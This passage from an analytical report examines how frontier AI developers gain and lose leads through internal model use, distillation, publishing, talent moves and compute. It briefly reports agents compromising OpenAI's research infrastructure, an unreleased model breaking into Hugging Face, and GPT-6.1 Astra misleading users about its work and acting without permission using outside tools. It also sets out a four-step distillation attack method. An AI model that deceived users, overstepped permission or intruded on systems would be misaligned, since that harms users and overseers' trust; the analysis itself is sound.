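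This estimate is very uncertain. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. It also applies only to well-specified tasks. AI assistance doesn't explain every jump in capability, either. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research and said that earlier models had not helped significantly.

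Anthropic's estimate is similar. In its public August risk report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below twofold and considered a higher figure plausible.

Outsiders can't check most of this or tell how large Anthropic's lead is, because the company redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, Anthropic knows things about speeding up research that its rivals don't, which is a reason to expect its lead to last.

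### What a head start is worth

Unlike these figures, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares researchers who have the newest model with researchers who have to wait for it. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, or further training, an AI model. METR randomly assigned each of them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved after eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and that task had a clear target, which is the kind of work that suits AI best.

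The pairing happens to resemble the position in early 2026. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, a model of Fable 5's class, 15 weeks before the public could use anything comparable. If all their work had gone 1.8 times as fast as their competitors', they would have done 27 weeks' worth in that time, a gain of 12 weeks. If only half had sped up by that factor, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.29 and a gain of about four weeks. Both estimates are probably too high for a race between the largest developers, because rivals such as Google and OpenAI also had unreleased models.

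When the developer releases the model, competitors get the same tool, but the developer keeps the work it has already done. Liberty asks whether such a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses", meaning whether it grows faster than the leader's abilities and methods spread to other developers. Small differences in how fast methods spread could decide whether the lead grows or shrinks. If each private period gains the leader four weeks, a rival that recovers five weeks between releases, by copying or by hiring, will slowly catch up, while one that recovers three will fall another week behind with every model.

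People who have the newest agents value them highly. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, so the result is better evidence of respondents' enthusiasm than of how much the agents increase their output.

A developer can't always use its best model freely. On July 20, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it moved Astra, a model that competitors didn't have, to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed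 fell by 59%. Researchers gave most of the freed chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

Anthropic expects that if AI systems did all the research, the supply of computing power would largely determine how fast it progressed. The advantage would then return to whoever had reserved the most chips.

### Early use in the rest of the company

Developers can use an unreleased model to speed up product development as well as research. On September 5, 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn’t generally available". He wrote that higher productivity had let his team bring some plans forward by six months, and that it would launch the results at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, instead of in mid-2027.

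This is the clearest statement from inside a developer that keeping a model private gave it an edge over competitors. It is a weak measurement of that edge, because Sottiaux was promoting a product built on Astra, he referred only to "some" plans, and the launches had not yet happened. Part of the six months also depended on work the team would do after Astra's release, when competitors could buy the same model.

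AI might also save developers time on engineering and maintenance. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic also uses hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of agents a day to maintain its code. At OpenAI, Codex with Astra wrote software for the company's new Jalapeño chip that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' versions on selected tasks. Cheaper maintenance and faster chips leave more money and computing power for the next model, so even work unrelated to research can add to the lead.

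Liberty describes the advantage a company gets from a model as the model's quality multiplied by how well the company puts it to work. A company that uses a slightly weaker model thoroughly could therefore gain more than a slower company with the best one. Early access helps a company use a model well, because its staff learn what the model is good for while competitors are still waiting for it.

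Competitors may benefit from a new release only briefly before a more capable model exists. On September 8, just after Astra's public release, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A group of agents had produced the solution using a model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable" than Astra.

### A constant lag with accelerating progress

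The AI Futures model, a forecast of how AI might take over AI research, gives an extreme example of how much a constant lag could eventually disadvantage outsiders. The numbers are for research uplift, which here means the factor by which AI tools speed up a research organisation's work on software.

| Date in the forecast | Staff with the newest model | Users three months behind | Users six months behind |
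|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In the forecast, AI becomes able to do all of a developer's coding in June 2028, outperforms the top human experts at nearly every intellectual task by February 2029, and is superintelligent by May. The figures for delayed users are the ones that staff had three or six months earlier, so 84 and 9 each appear twice. The two delayed figures for June 2028 are rough guesses.

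With a three-month lag, staff work 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028, 9 times as fast in February 2029 and 20 times as fast in May. If uplift multiplies by a factor g every month, the ratio between the two groups is

ratio = g^(lag in months).

Just before June 2028, uplift grows by a factor (g) of about 1.12 a month, so a three-month delay puts outsiders only slightly behind staff. Between November 2028 and February 2029, uplift rises from 9 to 84, which makes g about 2.1. At that rate, a one-month delay would leave outsiders working at less than half the speed of staff.

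This forecast assumes that automation keeps speeding up further automation. A shortage of chips or electricity could stop that, as could a limit on how good AI's research judgement can become. Anthropic considers such a stall possible but unlikely. The early part of the forecast may be too slow. Anthropic's estimate of just under 2 for mid-2026 is about what the table implies for March 2028, though the two may not measure exactly the same thing.

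The table also depends on outsiders eventually getting the same model and using it equally well for the same kind of work. But many won't be doing software research. A hospital or a ministry would probably gain less from either model, so the delay would set it back less than the table implies.

The assumption of a constant lag is too optimistic for a rival developer. A customer stays three months behind because the leader releases its models on schedule, but a rival has to do its own research to keep up. In February 2029, a rival with an uplift of 9 would be working at about a ninth of the leader's speed. Its lag would soon grow beyond three months unless it could copy the leader's methods or buy its models.

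## What lets other developers catch up?

A rival can copy part of what a leader has learned instead of discovering it again. A leader's abilities and methods spread to other developers, a process called diffusion, through its models' outputs, published research, former staff and products, and through open-weight models that anyone can download. Reaching a given level of capability also takes fewer chips each year, so a follower can get there with fewer than the leader used.

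### Distillation

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A company that trains on a competitor's outputs instead can gain abilities faster and for less money than by developing them itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese companies did this to Claude, in roughly four steps:

1. Get access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell access from networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.
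2. Pick an ability, such as coding or data analysis, and send tens of thousands of variations on prompts that exercise it.
3. Collect what is useful. This can be a finished answer, a set of practice tasks or a grade that Claude gives to another model's work. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a given answer.
4. Train the new model to imitate the answers and reasoning, or use the tasks and grades for reinforcement learning.

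By February 2026 Anthropic had counted over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting data, and MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Developers can therefore start collecting data almost as soon as a model is released, and most of the delay in catching up comes from the training that follows.

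*Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic accused seven companies of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba. That is more than nine times the February total, though some of the increase may come from better detection. US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in the same month. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), says distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

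These counts show that the copying was extensive, but not how much it contributed to any model's ability. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. The accusers also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argues that the copying explains much of the progress others cite as proof that the limits have failed.

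Distillation has limits. The follower still has to pretrain a model and pay for the chips to do it. It also has to wait for the leader to put a model on sale, then spend time training on that model's outputs while the leader works on the next one.

### Defences against copying

A single distillation request can look harmless, so Anthropic looks for patterns, such as hundreds of accounts sending similar prompts about one narrow skill. It shares the technical traces with other developers and cloud companies. It has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that fraudsters used most. It has also worked on making Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers.

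Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that by October, early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. With that reduction, a campaign of MiniMax's size would still collect between 130,000 and 1.3 million exchanges. The low end of that range is about the size of DeepSeek's whole campaign, as Anthropic counted it in February.

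Distillers also adapt. The US agencies described systems that switch access routes when one stops working and check the quality of answers for signs of a countermeasure. According to ClawBeat, some companies secretly passed their own customers' requests on to Claude, and some bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers these purchases harder to stop than direct copying. The conversations come from real users with real tasks, so Anthropic may find nothing unusual in the traffic.

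### Papers, people, products and open weights

Anyone can read published research on the day it appears, and a competent team can then try to reproduce it. Chinese developers have published freely. Moonshot published MuonClip, a version of the Muon optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), and DeepSeek published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need a second model to judge the first. The post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* estimates that Muon alone makes training about twice as efficient. The leaders can read these papers too, so the gap doesn't necessarily shrink when followers publish.

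The leading developers publish less about their methods. Anthropic had evidence removed from METR's review of its research speed, and METR found some of the removals hard to describe without revealing what they covered. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish charts of their models' pretraining loss in November and December 2026. The charts show how good the models are but don't explain how to match them.

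Researchers who change employers can bring knowledge that never appears in a paper, including which ideas failed. Researchers who left Meta helped found the French company Mistral, whose Mixtral model helped open-weight developers move towards GPT-4's level in December 2023. Hiring can also reveal a company's plans. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI's recruitment of Noam Brown and a paper on rewarding steps of reasoning were both hints of its reasoning models before it released one. Outsiders seldom learn what a new employee brought along, so it is hard to say how fast knowledge spreads this way.

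Even rivals who never train on a product's outputs can learn from it that a capability is possible and roughly what it takes, which spares them some dead ends. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, open-weight models began the reasoning era 12 points behind, compared with 36 points at the start of the previous era. But the US agencies say that DeepSeek also distilled American models to train R1, so imitating the product can't be credited as the only reason R1 followed so quickly.

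The same advance may have taken longer to spread among the largest American developers. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. One explanation is that Anthropic got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did.

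Open-weight releases help other developers catch up fastest. Anyone can download the model the same day, continue its training and build on it, which brings every follower up to that model's level but no further. These releases also draw away customers whose payments would have helped fund the leaders' next models. In August 2026, Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

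### If the leader never releases the model

Withholding a model shuts off the routes that depend on using it, while employees can still leave and other developers can still publish.

| Route | How fast it works | If the leader never releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Data collection can start within a day of release, and training takes longer | Closes for that model, but rivals can still copy the weaker ones on sale |
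| Published research | From the day of publication | Open for as long as the leader publishes its methods |
| Staff who change employer | Unknown | Stays open |
| Inference from a product | About four months from o1-preview to R1, with some help from distillation | Mostly closes, though announced results still show what is possible |
| Open-weight releases | The same day | Other developers' releases continue |

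Distillation may also still help rivals catch up, though less effectively, if developers keep their largest models private. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One expected developers to keep their largest models private, partly because releasing them "risks distillation", and to sell cheaper models distilled from them. A rival could then distill these cheaper models and indirectly gain some of the private model's ability.

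Other interviewees expected insiders to leak milestones, and mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities. A leak is less useful than access to the model, but a rival can learn from it which line of research is worth funding. The same is true of an official announcement, such as one about a famous mathematical proof by an unreleased model.

### Falling training costs

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need around six times less computing power each year to train a model of the same capability. If the saving accrues steadily, the share of the original computing power that a follower needs after m months is

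share = 6^(−m/12).

It is 55% after four months and 22% after ten. The follower gets this reduction only if it knows the better methods, so catching up this way depends on the routes above.

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan also thinks a developer could keep competing at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. Most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that figure.

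A training run of 10^26 operations is within reach of many companies and governments. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 25,000 of them would finish the run in just under four months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's supply at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so the run would need about one chip in every 800. It also estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the total supply.

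Kaplan's figure covers only "most" models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, which makes the claim stronger. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26. If so, a follower could match the mid-sized Claude models on a small budget but not the best ones, at least until methods improve again.

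*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, gives the figures behind Kaplan's argument. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. The gains came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. This is good evidence that capability can rise without a better pretrained model, but reinforcement learning also uses chips, so it doesn't show that developers can make these gains without more chips.

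### Computing power for experiments

The final training run is a small part of a frontier developer's spending. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Serving customers uses much of the rest, but developers also need chips to test ideas and generate training data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies put a lot of their computing power into experiments.

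Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for how people and chips combine:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If a follower has as much labour as the leader, including work done by AI, but a tenth of the computing power, it progresses at about 35% of the leader's speed. To make up the difference with labour alone, it would need 6.6 times as much as the leader has. The exponents are rough, but in any formula of this type, a shortage of chips slows a developer down.

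Some methods also work better at a larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: a design that saves a tenth at 10^20 operations might give a fourfold improvement at 10^25. A small developer that read about such a method would gain little from it, and might not notice its value in tests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises the question of whether past algorithmic progress would have been slower if fewer data centres had been built. If so, part of what Kaplan credits to algorithms depended on computing power.

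Catching up with an existing model is much cheaper than building the next one. A developer with a modest budget could stay a few months behind the leader for years without ever having enough chips to overtake it.

### A model of a growing or leaking lead

Simple arithmetic can show how these forces combine. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Let L be the leader's lead in months, s the lead it gains each month from having more money, chips and talent, and d the share of the lead that leaks away each month through diffusion. Then

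next month's lead = L + s − dL.

The lead stops changing when the leak, dL, equals the gain, s, so it settles at L = s/d. With s = 0.5 and d = 0.125, that is four months. A longer lead would shrink because the leak would exceed the gain, and a shorter one would grow.

Now suppose that a lead helps to produce more lead, because staff use the private model for research. If each month of lead adds k to the monthly gain, then

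next month's lead = L + s + kL − dL,

and the lead settles at s/(d − k). Once k reaches d, it never settles. The table starts from no lead at all.

| k | Lead settles at | Lead after one year | Lead after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 3.2 months | 4.0 months |
| 0.025 | 5 months | 3.6 months | 4.9 months |
| 0.1 | 20 months | 5.2 months | 12.0 months |
| 0.125 | no limit | 6.0 months | 18.0 months |
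| 0.15 | no limit | 6.9 months | 28.7 months |

After one year, the runaway cases are less than four months ahead of the stable ones. Published estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models differ from one another by more than that, so a year of such data would not be enough to tell which row of the table describes the industry.

The model also suggests that defences against copying matter much more when k is high. Suppose distillation accounts for a fifth of the leak and a developer blocks 90% of it, so that d falls from 0.125 to 0.1025. The lead after three years then rises from 4.0 to 4.8 months if k is zero, and from 12 to 17 months if k is 0.1. Withholding an AI model from release would have a similar effect because it also lowers d, and it might raise k too if the developer gave its researchers the chips that customers would have used.

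### Estimating the leak and the feedback

To estimate d, researchers would need to know when a leader first had each important method or ability, when each rival matched it, and how the rival did so. Changes in access offer natural experiments. For example, if Anthropic's new defences work and distillation matters, the Chinese companies' models should fall further behind in 2027 than they otherwise would. Comparing how fast rivals matched withheld and released models would show how much of the leak depends on release.

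Estimating k is harder, because it depends on how much more a developer's AI tools help it than its rivals' tools help them. If the same public models doubled the speed of every developer, research uplift would be large and k would be zero. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed compares the company with its own past, so it doesn't give k. The cause of the doubling is also in dispute:

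- METR credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.
- Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, on the grounds that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments.
- On nostalgebraist's reading, much of it could be a delayed gain from a method that OpenAI had first, which would make it a case of diffusion.

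METR's pilot experiment, in which Fable 5 made researchers about 1.8 times as fast, allows a rough guess at k. Anthropic's staff had a model of that class about 3.5 months before the public did. If all their research sped up that much, they would gain 0.8 months of lead a month, which makes k about 0.23. If only half of it did, k would be about 0.08. Both guesses are probably too high, because rivals have private models of their own. One guess is above 0.125, the invented value of d, and the other is below it, so even if that value were correct, this evidence wouldn't be enough to tell whether the lead would run away.

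Developers may start publishing better data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they report how much of their research is done by AI and how they divide up their computing power. Davidson wants them to publish how well this year's algorithms perform with last year's amount of computing power, which would distinguish progress due to better methods from progress due to more chips. Leaders and followers would both have to publish these figures.

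Kaplan's charts provide a first measurement of how far a developer's internal models are ahead of the ones it sells. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale in early December, scored 179.4. An internal model from September had already scored 181.8, and one from November scored 186.3. Anthropic had therefore been at least two months ahead of its own customers. Its lead over OpenAI is still unknown because the charts have no such score for OpenAI's unreleased model. The choice of measure also matters. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in 2022–2025, with no similar acceleration in its capability scores.

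On the public record, the leak has so far kept leads small. Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the best public models, and no large American developer has kept a clear lead over the others. But this evidence mostly concerns models that the leaders released, when every route to catching up was open. It is weaker evidence about a developer that stops releasing its best models. Withholding them would lower d just when better research tools might be raising k.

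The model is also too simple. It has one leader and one follower, and the follower can never overtake, whereas Anthropic caught up with OpenAI after the reasoning breakthrough of 2024. It assumes a steady leak, but Cloutier and colleagues describe cycles in which one developer jumps ahead and the others then close the gap. A withheld AI model may leak little for months and then a great deal in the week of its release. The values of k and d are also unlikely to stay constant. A chip shortage would lower k, and a leader with more to lose would guard its methods more closely, which would lower d. The leader can also decide to slow down. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and rivals that kept working could use that time to catch up.

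## Why would a developer keep its best model to itself?

A frontier developer with a new model can sell access to it or keep it for its own staff. Selling access brings in revenue and makes the company easier to fund, but it also uses chips that could go to research and gives rivals a model to copy. In 2026 the leading developers still released a strong new model every few months, but some observers expect such releases to eventually do the developer in the lead more harm than good.

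### The decision as an inequality

Suppose a developer is choosing between releasing its new model now and selling only its older ones for another year. Release pays if

R + B > vC + S + D + L.

- R is the extra revenue from selling the new model.
- B is the value of everything else a release brings: investors' confidence, feedback from users, recruits, and customers who stay.
- C is the computing power, in megawatts, that serving the model takes away from research, and v is what a megawatt of research is worth to the developer over the year.
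- S is the cost of safeguards and product work.
- D is the damage done by rivals who distil the model or use it to speed up their own research.
- L is the expected cost of lawsuits and political reaction, meaning the cost of each multiplied by its probability.

When a developer decides whether to sell access to its best model, the relevant cost of the chips is their opportunity cost, the value of their best other use. Their price doesn't affect the decision, because the developer pays it either way. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* uses Microsoft as an example. Microsoft's finance chief told investors that its cloud business would have grown by more than 40 percent if it had received all the company's newest chips, but Microsoft had given many of them to its own products and researchers.

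Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in August 2026 that a megawatt of AI computing costs roughly $10–15 million a year and that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*).

In an invented example, serving a new model would use 100 megawatts for a year and earn $40 million per megawatt, so R is $4 billion. Let B be $0.5 billion, S $0.3 billion, D $0.8 billion and L $0.4 billion. The benefits total $4.5 billion, and the costs are $1.5 billion plus the value of the research that the 100 megawatts could have supported. If research is worth $20 million per megawatt, the costs total $3.5 billion and the developer should release the model. If AI agents get better at research and its value rises to $40 million per megawatt, the costs total $5.5 billion and the developer should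 withhold it. The decision changes at $30 million per megawatt, even though the model, its customers and its dangers stay the same.

That result assumes a shortage of chips. If the developer could rent another 100 megawatts at $15 million per megawatt, it could serve customers and replace the lost research for $1.5 billion, so it should release the model no matter how much it valued research. But developers can't count on this, because most capacity is under contract before it is built, and Dylan Patel reported that SpaceX was charging $25–40 million per megawatt for ready-to-use computing power. The break-even point in the hypothetical example falls within that range.

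Selling a model also pays for later research. At $40 million of revenue per megawatt, a year of sales from one megawatt would rent about three megawatts for the following year at ordinary prices, but only one at SpaceX's highest price. So a developer that sells its model is trading research now for more research later. That trade gets worse as chips get more expensive, or if the developer believes that being a year late would make it lose the race.

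### The case that withholding will come to pay

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that as AI takes over AI research, developers will lose more and gain less by releasing their best models. He doesn't expect them to keep releasing these models by choice, so he wants a rule requiring it, which he thinks would also be safer.

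Much of the growing burden of releasing a model is ordinary work. The company has to build filters and a user interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and prepare its lawyers and press office. It also has to train the model for things customers want but AI research doesn't need, such as designing slides or making animated videos. All this takes staff and chips away from research, and a lost week means more lost progress when research is moving faster.

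Releasing a model may also become politically riskier. Patel thinks AI is a year or two from fully automating some white-collar jobs. Each release could then threaten another group of workers, and the developer might fear a public or government backlash that it could avoid by using the model quietly. Extra sales of current models would also matter less to a company that expects to reach superintelligence first, because it would earn far more from that.

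Anthropic's record so far gives little support to the argument about product work. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after twelve weeks, and Fable 5.2 came ten weeks later. Anthropic reused Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 and reduced how many harmless requests its filters blocked. A developer that has built filters for one model can adapt them for the next, so this work need not grow with every release. It could still increase sharply if a new model had a dangerous ability that the old filters didn't cover.

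Keeping a model private does not remove the political risk either. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. If a private model can also cause a scandal, then L, the extra liability that release creates in the inequality, is smaller than it looks.

The claim about benefits is harder to test. It holds only if the developer believes that arriving first will bring a lasting advantage and can find investors who will wait for it. Employees who spoke to Mills worried about the opposite, that executives would choose profits over safety and release models they shouldn't. They and Patel agree that developers will do whatever makes more money but disagree about which choice that is. Both could be right at different times, since v was probably lower in 2026 than it would be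 once AI could do most of the research.

### The case that money and rivals will force release

A model earns the most while it is among the best on sale. In *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall. A three-month delay can therefore cost much more than a quarter of the first year's revenue. Ball adds that investors are paying for $100 billion data centres on the assumption that developers will sell AI to the whole world, and that a hundred approved customers could not justify the expense.

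Withholding its best model can also leave a developer with fewer chips for research. According to Dylan Patel, the leading developers outbid everyone else for chips because they earn more from each megawatt. If they hold back their best models, rivals' products become competitive again, their revenue per megawatt stalls, and they can no longer pay the highest price. He saw this beginning in August, when OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 Astra.

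Even so, he expects developers to give customers a shrinking share of their chips. He put the split at 40% for customers, 50% for research and 10% for developing the models. Dwarkesh Patel asked how shareholders would react if a company with 20 gigawatts moved a tenth of it from customers to training, which could mean turning down $200 billion of revenue a year. Dylan Patel answered that executives and boards would do it anyway, because they expect building artificial general intelligence to be more profitable. He thought the shift had already started, since Anthropic kept adding chips while its monthly gains in revenue levelled off. But those gains could also have levelled off because customers were content with cheaper models.

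To keep its customers, the leading developer only has to offer a model about as good as its rivals' public models. If its private model is much better, it can withhold that model and lose few sales. A close race should therefore push developers to release models quickly, whereas a developer that pulled well ahead could release less without losing many customers. This fits Patel's argument about the leader.

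### What researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues asked 25 interviewees whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Seventeen of the 25 made the looser prediction that advanced coding or research systems would increasingly be reserved for companies or governments.

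The table gives the number of interviews in which each reason came up. One person could give several, including reasons for both outcomes.

| Reasons to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving a competitive advantage | 12 | Pressure to earn revenue and raise money | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
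| Security and fear of copying | 6 | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| | | Outsiders know uses the developer doesn't | 4 |
| | | Secrets leak anyway | 3 |

One former employee of a frontier company, making up a rough illustration in conversation, said that $100,000 of research computing might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. That is a tenfold return, while Dylan Patel described a roughly fivefold return at best from selling access. If both figures were right, research would already be the better use of a scarce chip.

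A start-up founder thought developers were less likely to keep their best models secret than people assume, because companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. A researcher at a frontier company thought developers had "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, since they know so little about any field except AI.

The sample included seven current and four former employees of frontier companies, nine academics, three people from other companies and two from non-profits. In groups that small, any difference between employers could reverse if one or two people changed their minds. The quoted arguments also didn't divide neatly by employer. A current frontier employee argued for release, while a PhD student expected companies to sell only cheaper models distilled from a private one. Views on automating AI research differed more clearly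 by employer. Staff at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People who expect obstacles have less reason to think v will rise.

The study is more useful as a catalogue of arguments than as a poll. Only 14% of the 182 researchers invited took part, and ten of the participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. A single author devised the categories of reasons, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers into "internal", "public" and "nuanced".

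The interviewers' broad definition covered any model able to contribute meaningfully to frontier AI development. Fable 5 fits that definition, given how much it sped up researchers in METR's pilot experiment, and Anthropic put it on general sale. The ten who expected secrecy were therefore wrong about that model, though they may be right about stronger ones.

By August 2026, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, according to Siegler (2026) in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* Vetting would tend to keep models inside the companies for longer. Those who had expected government intervention to bring models into the open were mostly thinking of other measures, and one imagined the FBI raiding a company that kept such a model to itself.

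### Selling something less than the best model

A developer can collect much of R without releasing everything it has. It can sell a smaller model distilled from the private one, which uses fewer chips per customer and gives less to rivals who copy it. It can also use the model privately for a while before releasing it, but if Ball is right, it then gives up some of the most profitable months. Anthropic has instead used tiered access, selling Fable to everyone and the less restricted Mythos only to vetted organisations.

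A developer could also sell finished work instead of access to a model. Some of the people Mills interviewed would keep frontier models inside the top companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. *Stratechery* expects Anthropic and OpenAI to compete directly with software companies, which would fit with keeping their best models private. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* proposes that developers go further and run whole companies of their own on internal models. Each approach would protect the model from copying, but the developer would have to learn many unfamiliar businesses. The frontier employee quoted above thought this lack of knowledge was the reason to sell access.

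A developer can gain some benefits without releasing a model. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped a popular index two weeks after its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI #192* that nobody outside Google could use it yet, but its scores could impress investors and recruits before Google had served any customers with it. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit in the same way from famous proofs by their unreleased models. If announcements provide much of B, release adds less than it seems to.

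### How long the strongest models stayed inside

The public record for 2026 gives at least a minimum wait for several models.

| Model | Inside the developer | Public access | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From February 24 | Never, but Fable 5, of the same class, came out on June 9 | 15 weeks to Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By mid-August | Gradually, from September 3 | At least two weeks |
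| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September | OpenAI cancelled a release planned for October | No end |
| Anthropic's internal model from September | From September | None by early December | At least two months |

The date OpenAI's staff first used Astra isn't public, so the real wait was probably longer than two weeks. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reports OpenAI's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. The release came two days after the date on Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1. That timing is consistent with the view that rivals pressure each other to release models, although OpenAI must have prepared the launch well before then.

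No completed wait is known to have matched GPT-4's 218 days, so there is no sign yet of the growing delay that Patel predicts. But the comparison leaves out the models that matter most to his argument, those not yet released, because nobody knows how long developers will hold them back. Faster progress also makes a wait of any given length matter more.

The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest exception. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model could do more work without help than earlier models but was worse in two respects. It sometimes misled users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model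 over safety concerns*). Customers had GPT-6.2 Astra instead by late November, so OpenAI lost only a month or two of sales by cancelling a launch that was days or weeks away.

### Safety, scarce chips or advantage?

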